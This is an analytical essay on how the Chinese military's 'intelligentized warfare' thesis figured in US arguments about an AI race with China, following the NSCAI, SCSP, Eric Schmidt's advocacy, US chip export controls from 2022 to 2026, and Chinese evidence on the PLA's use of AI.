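# Intelligentized warfare as evidence in the US–China AI race argument

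## The Chinese military's thesis and the US commission that cited it, 2017 to 2021

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, uses the term "intelligentized warfare" for war in which artificial intelligence (AI) shapes sensing, decisions, weapons and logistics. Many PLA officers and military scientists believe that AI is changing the form of war and that this gives China a chance to overtake the US military. Since 2021, American officials and advocates have cited this thesis, or the military threat it describes, as a reason for the United States to outpace China in AI.

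Reports that make the AI race argument use intelligentized warfare in different ways. Some cite the PLA's thesis by name. Others point to Chinese military AI in general, citing drones and contracts more than doctrine. Others base the argument only on how powerful AI will become, so Chinese writing on the subject hardly matters to it. A single report can switch between these arguments within a page, even though they need quite different evidence.

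### Where the thesis came from

PLA writers divide the modernization of armed forces into three stages. Mechanization equips them with tanks, aircraft and warships. Informatization links those machines through networks and sensors and arms them with precision weapons. Intelligentization adds AI throughout, from logistics and early warning to wargaming and commanders' decisions. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), which translates "intelligentized warfare" as "intelligent warfare", describes the battlefield the PLA imagines as one "dominated by AI and autonomy". The stages overlap in practice, and the PLA was still finishing its mechanization in 2019, when the Chinese government's defence white paper placed intelligentized warfare "on the horizon".

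The 1991 Gulf War made the second stage urgent. A US-led coalition with stealth aircraft, satellites and guided bombs routed Iraq's army in six weeks. That army was large, and much of its equipment was Soviet or Chinese in design, like the PLA's, so Chinese officers could easily imagine losing such a war themselves. The PLA has worked since the mid-1990s to close the gap with the United States, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *A Global Contest for Power and Influence* (2020), an annual report to Congress. In 2004, more than a decade before the AI thesis, it shifted its emphasis to leapfrogging the US military in certain areas of warfighting.

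AI suited that hope unusually well. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, gave an early and detailed account in English in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). Since the 1990s, she explained, the PLA had been working on "trump card" weapons aimed at weak points in American battle networks. It saw AI as a chance to compete in a field where the United States had no decisive lead yet and might never get one. A latecomer has much less experience to make up in a technology that nobody has mastered than in aircraft carriers, which other militaries have operated for decades. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, called this a "rare strategic opportunity".

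China also feared falling behind the American military. The 2019 white paper warns of "technology surprise" and a widening technological generation gap.

That fear came from the Third Offset Strategy, which the Pentagon launched in the mid-2010s to regain its military edge through learning systems, teams of humans and machines, and networked autonomous weapons. The first "offset" against a rival's advantages had been nuclear weapons, and the second had been stealth, precision strike and battle networks. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Kania traced how closely PLA strategists watched the Third Offset and argued that their reaction to it shaped the priority the PLA gave to military innovation under Xi Jinping. The Pentagon had adopted the strategy because China and Russia were building better battle networks of their own.

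In March 2016 Google's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go. Within months the PLA's Joint Staff Department cited the match as a demonstration of what AI could do for command and wargaming. In October 2017 Xi told the Party Congress to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization", which turned an idea strategists had been discussing into an instruction.

So the thesis that Americans read in translation is partly an American idea. PLA officers concluded that AI will transform war largely from reading Pentagon documents, so their agreement with the Pentagon is much weaker evidence for that claim than if they had reached it independently.

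### The race argument, step by step

The argument from the PLA thesis to American policy usually arrives in one breath. It has at least five steps:

1. PLA leaders expect AI to decide future wars.
2. China will therefore build forces around AI.
3. China could succeed, and gain an advantage over the US military.
4. The United States must therefore stay ahead.
5. To stay ahead, it should speed up its own AI development or restrict China's.

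PLA writings are good evidence for the first step, though Kania cautioned in 2017 that views inside the PLA probably differed and that it did not appear to have a formal strategy for AI. The writings also lend some support to the second step, because an order from Xi tends to bring funding. But doctrine can precede procurement by years, so establishing what China is building requires evidence from budgets, contracts, exercises and units in the field.

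On the third step, the writings are weak evidence in either direction. Officers who want funds for AI have reason to make it sound decisive. The same military literature also contains plenty of doubt, and *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collects Chinese experts' complaints. The argument also assumes that the PLA is right about AI, though armies have believed in weapons that disappointed them.

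No Chinese text can establish the last two steps, because they concern American interests and the likely effects of American policy. If the PLA does build drone swarms that threaten aircraft carriers, the United States could respond with better air defences, a larger civilian research budget or an embargo on chips, and an essay by a PLA colonel gives no reason to prefer one to another. The history of the Third Offset also suggests that the fifth step can reinforce the first, since an American push for military AI helped persuade the PLA that AI would decide wars. Kania described the relationship as a security dilemma, in which each side's attempt to protect itself alarms the other. She thought uncertainty made it worse, because outsiders cannot see how good a military's software is and may overestimate it.

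### How the thesis reached the commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019. According to the commission's *Preface*, its task was to recommend how the country should develop AI for its security and defence. Members of Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work was vice chair. Work had been the leading public advocate of the Third Offset as deputy secretary of defense.

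The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) says in its introduction that China saw AI as a way to offset American conventional superiority by "leapfrogging" to a new generation of technology. The next sentence says that China's military "has embraced 'intelligentized war'", investing for example in swarming drones to contest US naval supremacy. A footnote cites two sources, both by Kania: her June 2019 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission and the first page of her April 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution.

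On the cited first page of *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) described significant Chinese investment in swarming and other military uses of AI, but called the PLA's path in AI-enabled and autonomous weapons "uncertain". She added that public information was not enough to judge with high confidence how mature these weapons were, or whether the PLA had fielded the more autonomous ones. A few pages later she reported no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met its own definition of an "AI weapon". The Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, had still not published a strategy for military AI.

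Kania also wrote that China lacked specialized AI chips and had too few engineers with the right experience, and that the PLA would have to solve problems of testing and training before it could make serious use of such weapons. In her Hoover essay, she noted that a state-owned company had flown 67, then 119, then 200 fixed-wing drones together, but she cautioned that a swarm's size is a poor measure of its capability and that an observer cannot tell from a demonstration how autonomous the drones are.

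Concern about stability recurs throughout this work. Kania worried that the PLA, in its hurry to catch up, might deploy weapons that were "unsafe, untested, or unreliable", and the commissioners shared that worry. Kania also worried about how the two militaries were affecting each other. She considered the phrase "arms race" inadequate for a technology with so many uses, and The Diplomat billed Gady's (2020) interview with her, *Elsa B. Kania on Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition*, as a conversation about the "fallacy" of an AI arms race.

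Another witness at the 2019 hearing, Jeff Ding, who studies Chinese AI, pointed to the American advantage in foundational AI and China's comparative success in business applications, according to CSET's *Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI*, a summary of that day's testimony.

None of this makes the commission's sentence false. "Embraced" fairly describes what Xi and the PLA's strategists had said, and the investment was real. The sentence supports the first step of the race argument and part of the second. But the commission left out how confident Kania was in her claims, and with that nearly everything in her work that bears on the third step.

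The commission published its 756-page final report on March 1, 2021, and kept the line about leapfrogging. The executive summary and the online summary of the chapter on warfare, the parts busy officials were most likely to read, don't mention the thesis by name. There the commission argues more generally that China is "organized, resourced, and determined" to win the technology competition, and that human operators cannot defend against attacks at machine speed without AI of their own. The second point would apply to any capable adversary. The commissioners could have made almost the same case if the PLA had never coined the word "intelligentized".

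### The forecast and the recommendations

The forecast that drew the headlines has a weaker and a stronger version. The executive summary of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* says China has the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within ten years unless current trends changed. The stronger version, which Army Times quoted on publication, is that without action the United States "will likely lose its leadership position in AI to China" in that time. The commission also forecast that the US armed forces could lose their technical advantage within the decade if they did not adopt AI faster.

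The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted the US military to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Its *AI and Warfare* defines this as troops having basic digital literacy and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The commission also wanted the government to double its spending on non-defence AI research each year, to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. It called for three times as many national AI research institutes, an academy to train digital staff for the government, and a technology council under the vice president.

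The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. It called for funding American factories and working with allies to control exports of the equipment used to make advanced semiconductors. Export controls became prominent again with the chip controls of 2022. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work put the cost of reviving American chip making at perhaps $35 billion. They called a further $40 billion for federal AI research "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow.

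Very little of this depends on what the PLA believes. The commission argued for chip factories because a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. The research money was meant for a contest over economic and scientific leadership as much as a military one. Only the 2025 target for the armed forces is at all a direct response to the PLA thesis, and the commissioners based even that mostly on their own view of how AI will change war.

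### The commission's cautions and Klare's criticism

The commissioners acknowledged the dangers of haste. In the January draft they quoted the basketball coach John Wooden's motto, "be quick, but don't hurry", and described some current AI systems as narrow and brittle. They wrote that badly designed autonomous weapons could raise the risk of military escalation. The final report proposes that the United States declare publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. It also proposes that the United States find venues to discuss with its competitors how AI affects stability in a crisis, and develop international standards for testing and using autonomous weapons.

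It is hard to see how an official could follow both halves of the advice. The chapter on warfare recommends that senior leaders "accept higher uncertainty and risk in pursuing new technologies", with a deadline less than five years away. Much of the draft's concern about hurrying is that failures would make the public lose confidence in AI. It treats delay as the larger danger because the next generation would have to use old equipment against a modern adversary.

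Michael Klare, a scholar of peace and security studies, saw a "distinct Cold War character" in the draft of the commission's final report, with AI taking the place of ballistic missiles. In *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, Klare (2021) credited the commissioners for their passage on escalation and traced it to a meeting in November 2020. Arms control experts had warned them there that automated command systems could push a battle towards nuclear use faster than people could follow. The experts wanted automatic "tripwires" to prevent escalation without human approval. The commissioners still ruled out a binding ban on autonomous weapons because they thought Russia or China would probably not keep its promises.

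Klare was harsher after publication. In The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, he compared the leapfrogging line to the weapons "gaps" of the Cold War. The comparison has some merit, because the missile gap that alarmed Washington around 1960 turned out to favour the United States. Klare expected the commission's programme to fuel a new arms race, take resources from other priorities such as medical research and climate, and lead to discrimination against Chinese scholars. He exaggerated in predicting that leading universities would become outposts of the Defense Department, which the commissioners had not proposed. But he also urged members of Congress to ask whether AI would be the determining factor on future battlefields. The commissioners had largely assumed that it would, and the PLA's agreement with them did not show that they were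 right.

The commission's forecast of lost American leadership in AI runs to 2031. As of December 2026, the strongest public AI models are American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese laboratories make the best downloadable models, which trail the American leaders by some months. China has not taken the lead, but the gap is small. The American lead does not show that the commissioners were wrong, because they forecast what would happen if the United States did nothing, and it went on to do a good deal.

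## Schmidt's advocacy and the chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

After the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt set up the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit policy organization, to continue the commission's work. Ylli Bajraktari, who had run the commission's staff, became SCSP's chief executive, and Robert Work joined its board of advisers. SCSP pressed the US armed forces to adopt AI faster. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced chips to China, going further than the commission had recommended.

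### SCSP's reports on war with China

SCSP stated the PLA thesis more boldly than the commission had. *The Future of Conflict and the New Requirements of Defense*, a chapter of its September 2022 report, says the PLA wants to be among "the first movers in a new way of war" and so leapfrog the United States to become the world's dominant military power. The chapter lists seven trends that intelligentization would bring, including a shift "from big eats small to fast eats slow".

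In October SCSP's defence panel published a longer paper, also called *The Future of Conflict and the New Requirements of Defense*, which repeated the passage and added footnotes. The seven trends come from one 2022 article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper. The sentence about first movers and world dominance has no footnote of its own. Chinese officers do write about leapfrogging, as Kania had documented, but SCSP cited no evidence that the PLA expects AI to make it the world's dominant force.

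The panel assessed China's chances of success more fairly than the commission had. It noted that the PLA has little experience of joint operations, discourages initiative in junior officers and often promotes people for loyalty. Much of what alarmed the panel, such as China's long-range missiles and dense air defences, had little to do with AI. The PLA's plan for a war today is to break the networks that connect American sensors, commanders and weapons. SCSP presented intelligentized warfare as the PLA's plan for a later war.

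In May 2023, Lynch, Lee and colleagues (2023) warned in *Offset-X* that China meant to integrate mechanization, informatization and intelligentization by 2027, which would put it in a position to take Taiwan by force. They cited the Pentagon's 2022 report on the Chinese military, but the Pentagon had written that the PLA wanted to "accelerate the integrated development" of the three by 2027, which is a weaker goal than completing it. The Pentagon added that achieving this goal could give Beijing better options against Taiwan.

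Offset-X takes its name from the three earlier American offset strategies. Lynch and colleagues wanted small, dispersed units that could keep fighting after losing their communications, closer teamwork between people and machines, and software that the armed forces could update faster than the PLA. They also wanted the ability to undermine Chinese censorship, because they thought a government that relies on controlling information would be vulnerable to this. The strategy requires the Pentagon to use what American companies already sell, but very little of it requires the United States to build better AI models than China.

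*Offset-X Evolved*, the revised strategy of September 2025 (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the difference, perhaps unintentionally. It opens with a fictional war over Taiwan in 2027, which the United States loses. American drones perform well but run out, while Chinese factories keep producing more. Software fixes take weeks to reach the front. In this story "American companies were leading the AI revolution", but their lead doesn't prevent defeat because the government is too slow to use it. SCSP's own scenario therefore counts against the simplest form of the race argument, in which faster AI development keeps the country safe.

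The PLA thesis also plays a smaller part. Lyons and colleagues mention intelligentization when they recall the 2023 report, but they take their evidence about war mainly from Ukraine, Gaza and the Red Sea. In the opening letter, Schmidt and Bajraktari propose a new way of fighting based on sensors, AI and autonomy. This argument is better supported than one based on Chinese military essays, since people have watched these weapons work, and it also applies to any enemy with enough drones.

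### Schmidt's recent statements and his investments

Schmidt has made the same case under his own name. In a 2024 essay, he and Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the US military needed an overhaul for AI warfare, Business Insider reported. In *AI & Drones*, a 2026 Noema interview, he called the changes he had seen in Ukraine "the largest revolution in military affairs in history" and said most Western militaries had not yet absorbed them.

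Schmidt has recently sounded less combative about China. He told a conference in San Francisco on 22 October 2026 that the American lead in AI had shrunk from one or two years to about six months, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). He also predicted that most countries would use Chinese models, and said that the competition was not zero-sum and that China was not an enemy of the United States. China Daily is owned by the Chinese state and had a strong incentive to select those remarks.

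Schmidt has also voiced doubts about the chip controls. A talk he gave at one of SCSP's AI expos spread on Chinese social media in June 2026. ITHome's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026) reports him as saying that he and others in government had worked very hard to keep AI chips out of China, and that the policy had seemed to work but was starting to fail because Chinese developers were building top models on weaker hardware.

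Schmidt has money in the industries he wants the government to support. He has long been a large shareholder in Google's parent company, and he invested in Anthropic in 2021. He has also founded companies that, according to Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, became "key innovators of battlefield drone warfare" in Ukraine. One of them, Swift Beat, agreed in July 2025 to supply Ukraine with hundreds of thousands of drones. SCSP's annual expo brings buyers and sellers together. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war* (Goldman, 2025) describes technology executives mingling there with uniformed officers while drones buzzed overhead.

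CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and funds connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. Walter Shaub, a former head of the US Office of Government Ethics, said this was a conflict of interest, but legal. Schmidt's spokesperson replied that he had followed all the rules. Critics infer that he profits from raising alarm.

The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't make the alarm false, and Schmidt raised it before he founded the drone companies. His interests matter most when SCSP gives advice on spending. Lyons and colleagues complain that startups win less than 1% of defence procurement. They want an innovation budget starting at 1% or more of the department's total, which would be nearly $10 billion a year. Companies like Schmidt's would compete for that money, so the proposal needs support from people with no prospect of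 receiving it.

### The official case for the chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, issued the controls on 7 October 2022. It reasoned that the chips go into the supercomputers and data centres where developers train and run AI. The bureau wrote that China was using such systems to improve the "speed and accuracy" of its military decisions, planning and logistics, and in autonomous systems for tasks such as jamming and signals intelligence. Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to remove barriers between civilian industry and the military, a chip sold to a civilian buyer could end up serving the PLA, and the seller might have no way of knowing.

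The bureau's concerns included AI in command posts, the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and surveillance of Chinese citizens. For the nuclear concern, it could point to four Chinese organizations that the US government had already blacklisted over supercomputers believed to be used in nuclear explosive work. It gave no comparable example of AI speeding up a PLA decision.

Officials based their case on Chinese military AI in general and on the power of the technology. The PLA's term "intelligentized warfare" does not appear in the reasons the Bureau of Industry and Security gives in the rule, or in its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).

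The rule nevertheless has a documented link to Schmidt's commission. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary responsible for export administration, explained the rule to companies the following week. Her *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) quotes the commission's final report, both its description of AI as "the quintessential 'dual-use' technology" and its claim that a machine able to perceive and act faster and more accurately than a human brings an advantage "in any field—civilian or military".

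Both passages concern what AI can do for anyone. Kendler did not quote the commission on Chinese leapfrogging, though she could have. So officials borrowed the commission's view of AI when they made the public case for the controls, but her briefing is no evidence that the PLA thesis persuaded them.

### Denying the military chips, or keeping the largest lead

Kendler gave a second, much broader reason for the rule. She cited Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who had said the United States should stop settling for a "relative" advantage in technologies such as advanced chips and keep "as large of a lead as possible". Sullivan announced this on 16 September 2022 at a summit that SCSP hosted, four days after SCSP published its report. The commission had wanted to stay at least two generations ahead in chips, but Sullivan rejected the idea that a couple of generations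 was enough.

The two aims can lead to different decisions. Suppose American inspectors could confirm that a Chinese hospital's data centre never did any work for the PLA. An official who wanted only to deny chips to the military could approve the sale, but one who wanted the largest possible lead would refuse, because the data centre would still add to China's strength in AI. Harm to civilian companies is an unwanted side effect of the first aim but much of the purpose of Sullivan's.

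Kendler told companies that her office had drawn the rule narrowly to spare commerce. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an October 2022 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes something more ambitious. The government was "strangling large segments of the Chinese technology industry", and it did so at four points:

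- It cut off the best AI chips.
- It kept Chinese designers who used American software from having advanced AI chips made abroad.
- It restricted the equipment that Chinese factories needed to make advanced chips.
- It restricted the parts that China would need to build such equipment itself.

The last three points answered an objection critics had raised in September, when news of the first restrictions on Nvidia came out. Nvidia then made about 95% of AI chip sales in China, and the critics argued that if it had to leave, its revenue would go to Chinese rivals and help them catch up. CSIS found that reasoning sound for a ban on chips alone, which is why the government also restricted the means of making them. For some Chinese factories, the controls aimed to push production below the level they had already reached. That is hard to explain as a way of keeping particular goods from the PLA,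 but it fits Sullivan's aim very well.

### How the chip threshold worked

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second (300 TOPS) on 16-bit numbers and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Officials added the data-transfer requirement so that the rule would cover chips meant for data centres, where thousands work together on one model, but not those in game consoles.

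Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has a link of 600 gigabytes per second, so exporting it to China required a licence, which officials would deny by default. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing speed but needed no licence because its link ran at 400 gigabytes per second.

The A800's slower link may reduce its overall speed only slightly. If each chip computes for one second and then sends 60 gigabytes to its neighbours, sending takes 0.10 seconds on the A100 and 0.15 seconds on the A800. The whole step then takes 1.15 seconds instead of 1.10, which is less than 5% longer. The difference grows when chips have to exchange more data, but engineers can reduce it by sending data while the chips compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a newer Nvidia chip with a similarly reduced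 link.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link-speed test. It now multiplied a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, and set the main limit at 4,800, or 300 times 16. The A800 scores 312 times 16, or 4,992, so it now needed a licence, as the A100 did. The bureau also added a limit on performance per unit of chip area, so that sellers couldn't avoid the main limit by selling many smaller chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which fell below the new limits.

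| Nvidia chip | TOPS at 16 bits | Link (GB/s) | Score | Above the 2022 limits? | Above the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | 4,992 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 400 | 4,992 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 2,368 | No | No |
| H200 | 989 | 900 | 15,824 | Yes | Yes |

### The rationale changes, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China. As with the 2022 controls, the concern was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The administration reversed itself in July, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

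In December 2025 President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the sales. The H200's performance score is more than three times the limit that had blocked exports of the A100. In January 2026 the bureau replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

Supporters of these sales also said they wanted the United States to win the AI race. They thought it would win if the world built on American chips, whereas Sullivan had wanted to keep the chips from China. The same goal had led to opposite policies within three years. The sales were harder to reconcile with the military argument for the controls. If military-civil fusion makes every Chinese buyer a possible supplier to the PLA, a payment to the US Treasury doesn't reduce the danger.

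The United States tightened its controls again in November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting time on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, so the chips never had to enter China. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The rule applies to ordinary Chinese AI developers as well as suppliers to the PLA, so US policy is again close to Sullivan's aim.

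Older controls had also failed to keep many restricted chips out of China. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) put the value of restricted Nvidia chips held by Chinese companies and the Chinese military at $10 billion. At $30,000 a chip, that would be more than 300,000 chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws.

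The new rule may hurt Chinese developers more than the old ones did. Unnamed sources told The Business Times (November 2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all foreign computing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimated that China could lag by up to nine months, which would put the United States three months further ahead than Schmidt's estimate of six.

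### Can controls separate civilian from military AI?

Critics object that the controls mostly restrict civilian AI. The companies that want tens of thousands of advanced chips run search engines, online shops and chatbots, and few of their products are related to war. These critics argue that the US government has used a military argument to justify holding back a commercial rival.

Defenders of the controls reply that officials already tried to separate military from civilian buyers and failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. According to CSIS, shell companies bought the processors instead, and the university went on building leading supercomputers with them. The government concluded that it could keep chips from the PLA only by ending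 sales to everyone in China.

The Xeon case shows that a ban on named military buyers doesn't work, but not that a ban on the whole country keeps chips from the PLA. Chinese military laboratories have tried to buy restricted chips in small numbers, and a laboratory that needs eight of them to test a targeting program can find a smuggler. It is much harder for a company to get the 50,000 it needs for a new model, so a limit on quantity most hurts the buyers who need the most chips, and at present they are mainly civilian.

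A better defence of the controls is that if the PLA comes to rely on the most capable models, it will probably get them from Chinese companies, so slowing those companies would slow the PLA too. The civilian harm would then serve a military purpose. But this holds only if the PLA needs frontier models, and much of what the bureau listed in 2022, such as radar and jamming, can run on far smaller systems.

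## What Chinese sources show about the military's use of AI

Whether chip controls slow the PLA depends on how it uses AI, and outsiders have four kinds of evidence about that. Leaders' speeches show what the Party has ordered. Articles by PLA authors show what the military's thinkers hope for and worry about. Purchasing records show what units try to buy and sometimes what they pay. Systems in service would show what the PLA can do, but very little about them is public.

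### What Xi has ordered

In July 2026 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, to expand the military use of unmanned intelligent technologies and "gradually establish an intelligent military system". The official account, Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), has one sentence on AI and also covers political loyalty, combat training and weapons testing. Reuters' *China’s Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026) leads with corruption.

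The speech is good evidence that AI is still a priority nine years after Xi first told the PLA to speed up intelligentization, but poor evidence of progress. CSET has cautioned that high-level plans are a weak guide to AI development in practice, and that critics may dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk". Xi also asked for better supervision of major projects, which suggests he isn't sure the PLA is spending its money well.

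### What PLA authors hope for

Military writers go into much more detail, but they don't set policy. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon, 2021) calls these writings "not authoritative" and mentions one writer who expected Star Wars to "become a reality".

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. Takagi is a colonel in Japan's army, and National Defense University Press in Washington published the study. Of the articles, 132 mentioned intelligentization. The most common use was command decisions, with 40 articles, compared with 27 on unmanned weapons and 10 on battlefield awareness.

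Some of these writers expected AI to take over command in three stages. At first a commander would ask a language model about similar wars in the past. Later the model would write whole operational plans, and eventually it would dominate decisions during battle. They argued that AI might soon outdo most commanders, citing its scores on the American bar exam and a biology olympiad. Those tests have known answers and no enemy trying to mislead the candidate, so the scores are weak evidence of how well AI would command in war.

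Engineers have narrower aims. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation paper by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), reviewed more than 100 journal articles and news pieces published between January 2024 and July 2025, drawing on 16 journals in which PLA researchers publish. Most of the research concerned the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Researchers were trying to spot small targets from drones, identify what an enemy radar is doing, guide missiles and guess whether an approaching drone is a scout, an attacker or a decoy.

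Two writers from an air defence brigade proposed choosing weapons roughly as a taxi app chooses drivers. Commanders would publish a live list of targets, and software would assign each one to the weapon best able to hit it.

Logistics was the other main theme. Army, navy and air force units reported using AI to manage warehouses, and researchers wanted it to predict when equipment would fail.

Wang and colleagues warned that journal articles may not represent what the PLA does. They could read only the abstracts of some articles, and they had no good way to tell an important paper from a trivial one. Several of the journals they used also publish Chinese AI research in general.

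### What worries them

*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 CSET paper, covers an earlier period. It reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead in military AI. A group at Tsinghua University, one of China's best technical universities, described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy", though CSET thought this might be an overstatement.

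Many of the complaints were about data. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still kept some of its data on paper. China has little combat data because it has not fought a war in more than four decades. Its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting, so they are a poor substitute. Others complained about Chinese sensors, fragile communications and AI systems that can't explain their recommendations to a commander.

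The 59 papers may overstate or understate the PLA's weaknesses. An engineer seeking a research grant benefits from describing a gap, while an officer who criticizes the PLA in print may damage his or her career. Only 20 of the papers came from people affiliated with the PLA, and even they may not have known about secret projects.

RAND found many of the same worries about data in the later articles, along with concern about the officers who would use AI. The PLA uses the term "five incapables" for commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make their own decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Writers proposed AI courses for these commanders. The writers also feared that enemies would feed false signals to Chinese systems, and that officers would end up in "information cocoons", seeing only the options their software offered.

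The PLA hopes AI will help with the same weakness. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that the PLA values decision-support software partly because it distrusts its officers' judgment. But an officer needs good judgment to notice when the software is wrong, so the units that most need this help may be the least able to use it safely.

RAND and CSET disagree about how much Chinese experts worry about AI causing a war. Wang and colleagues at RAND found that these experts paid little attention to escalation, uncontrolled AI or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. CSET found that most of the Chinese authors it studied thought emerging technologies could make pre-emptive strikes more likely and escalation harder to control. Takagi found warnings in PLA Daily that unmanned weapons might escape human control, or that combat might move too fast for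 political leaders to stop it.

The choice of articles probably explains much of the difference. RAND's list includes journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, and an engineer writing there about missile guidance has little reason to discuss a nuclear crisis. CSET's selection included papers on strategic stability, and most of its authors worked outside the PLA. RAND's finding is therefore weak evidence that Chinese officers don't care about escalation. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the PLA might discuss such subjects in classified journals or leave them to civilian experts.

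### What the PLA buys

Purchasing records are harder to dismiss than statements. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The PLA published 1,039 of these notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about a fifth.

The 2,090 notices that gave a price came to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract. These are small sums for China's military, which spends several hundred billion dollars a year. The figures cover only public notices, so the true total is almost certainly higher.

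The records also bear on military-civil fusion, the policy American officials cited when they restricted chip sales to all of China. State-owned defence companies and military-linked research institutions were the largest suppliers, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts. iFlytek Digital won the most, with 20, including one for translating speech and another for helping officers make decisions. The researchers could not tell whether the fusion policy had led to these contracts, but American officials were right that civilian companies supply the PLA with AI. The US government had sanctioned very few of these companies.

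Probasco and colleagues studied an earlier stage of buying, when the PLA invites companies to make offers. They gathered more than 9,000 of these requests from 2023 and 2024 and closely read those about command, intelligence, communications and targeting. Units wanted to detect American ships and submarines, interfere with satellites and produce deepfakes. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once, at distances of over 200 miles.

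Many budgets were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. The researchers concluded that the PLA was running many cheap experiments and probably expected some to fail. They found no requests for major weapons systems. They also could not tell which experiments had worked or whether any unit had adopted the results.

### The search for American chips

Other records show that the PLA sought chips the United States had tried to keep from it. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records. The buyers included PLA units and defence universities, and the supply network included 374 companies, some of them shells. Some sellers hid American chips inside servers described as Chinese. Costello found that the controls had caused friction and shortages but had not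 stopped the trade. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reports that a blacklisted university with close PLA ties bought the chips in October 2026.

These purchases contradict Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. Nvidia spokesperson John Rizzo made a better argument, replying that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, far more than the records show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*.

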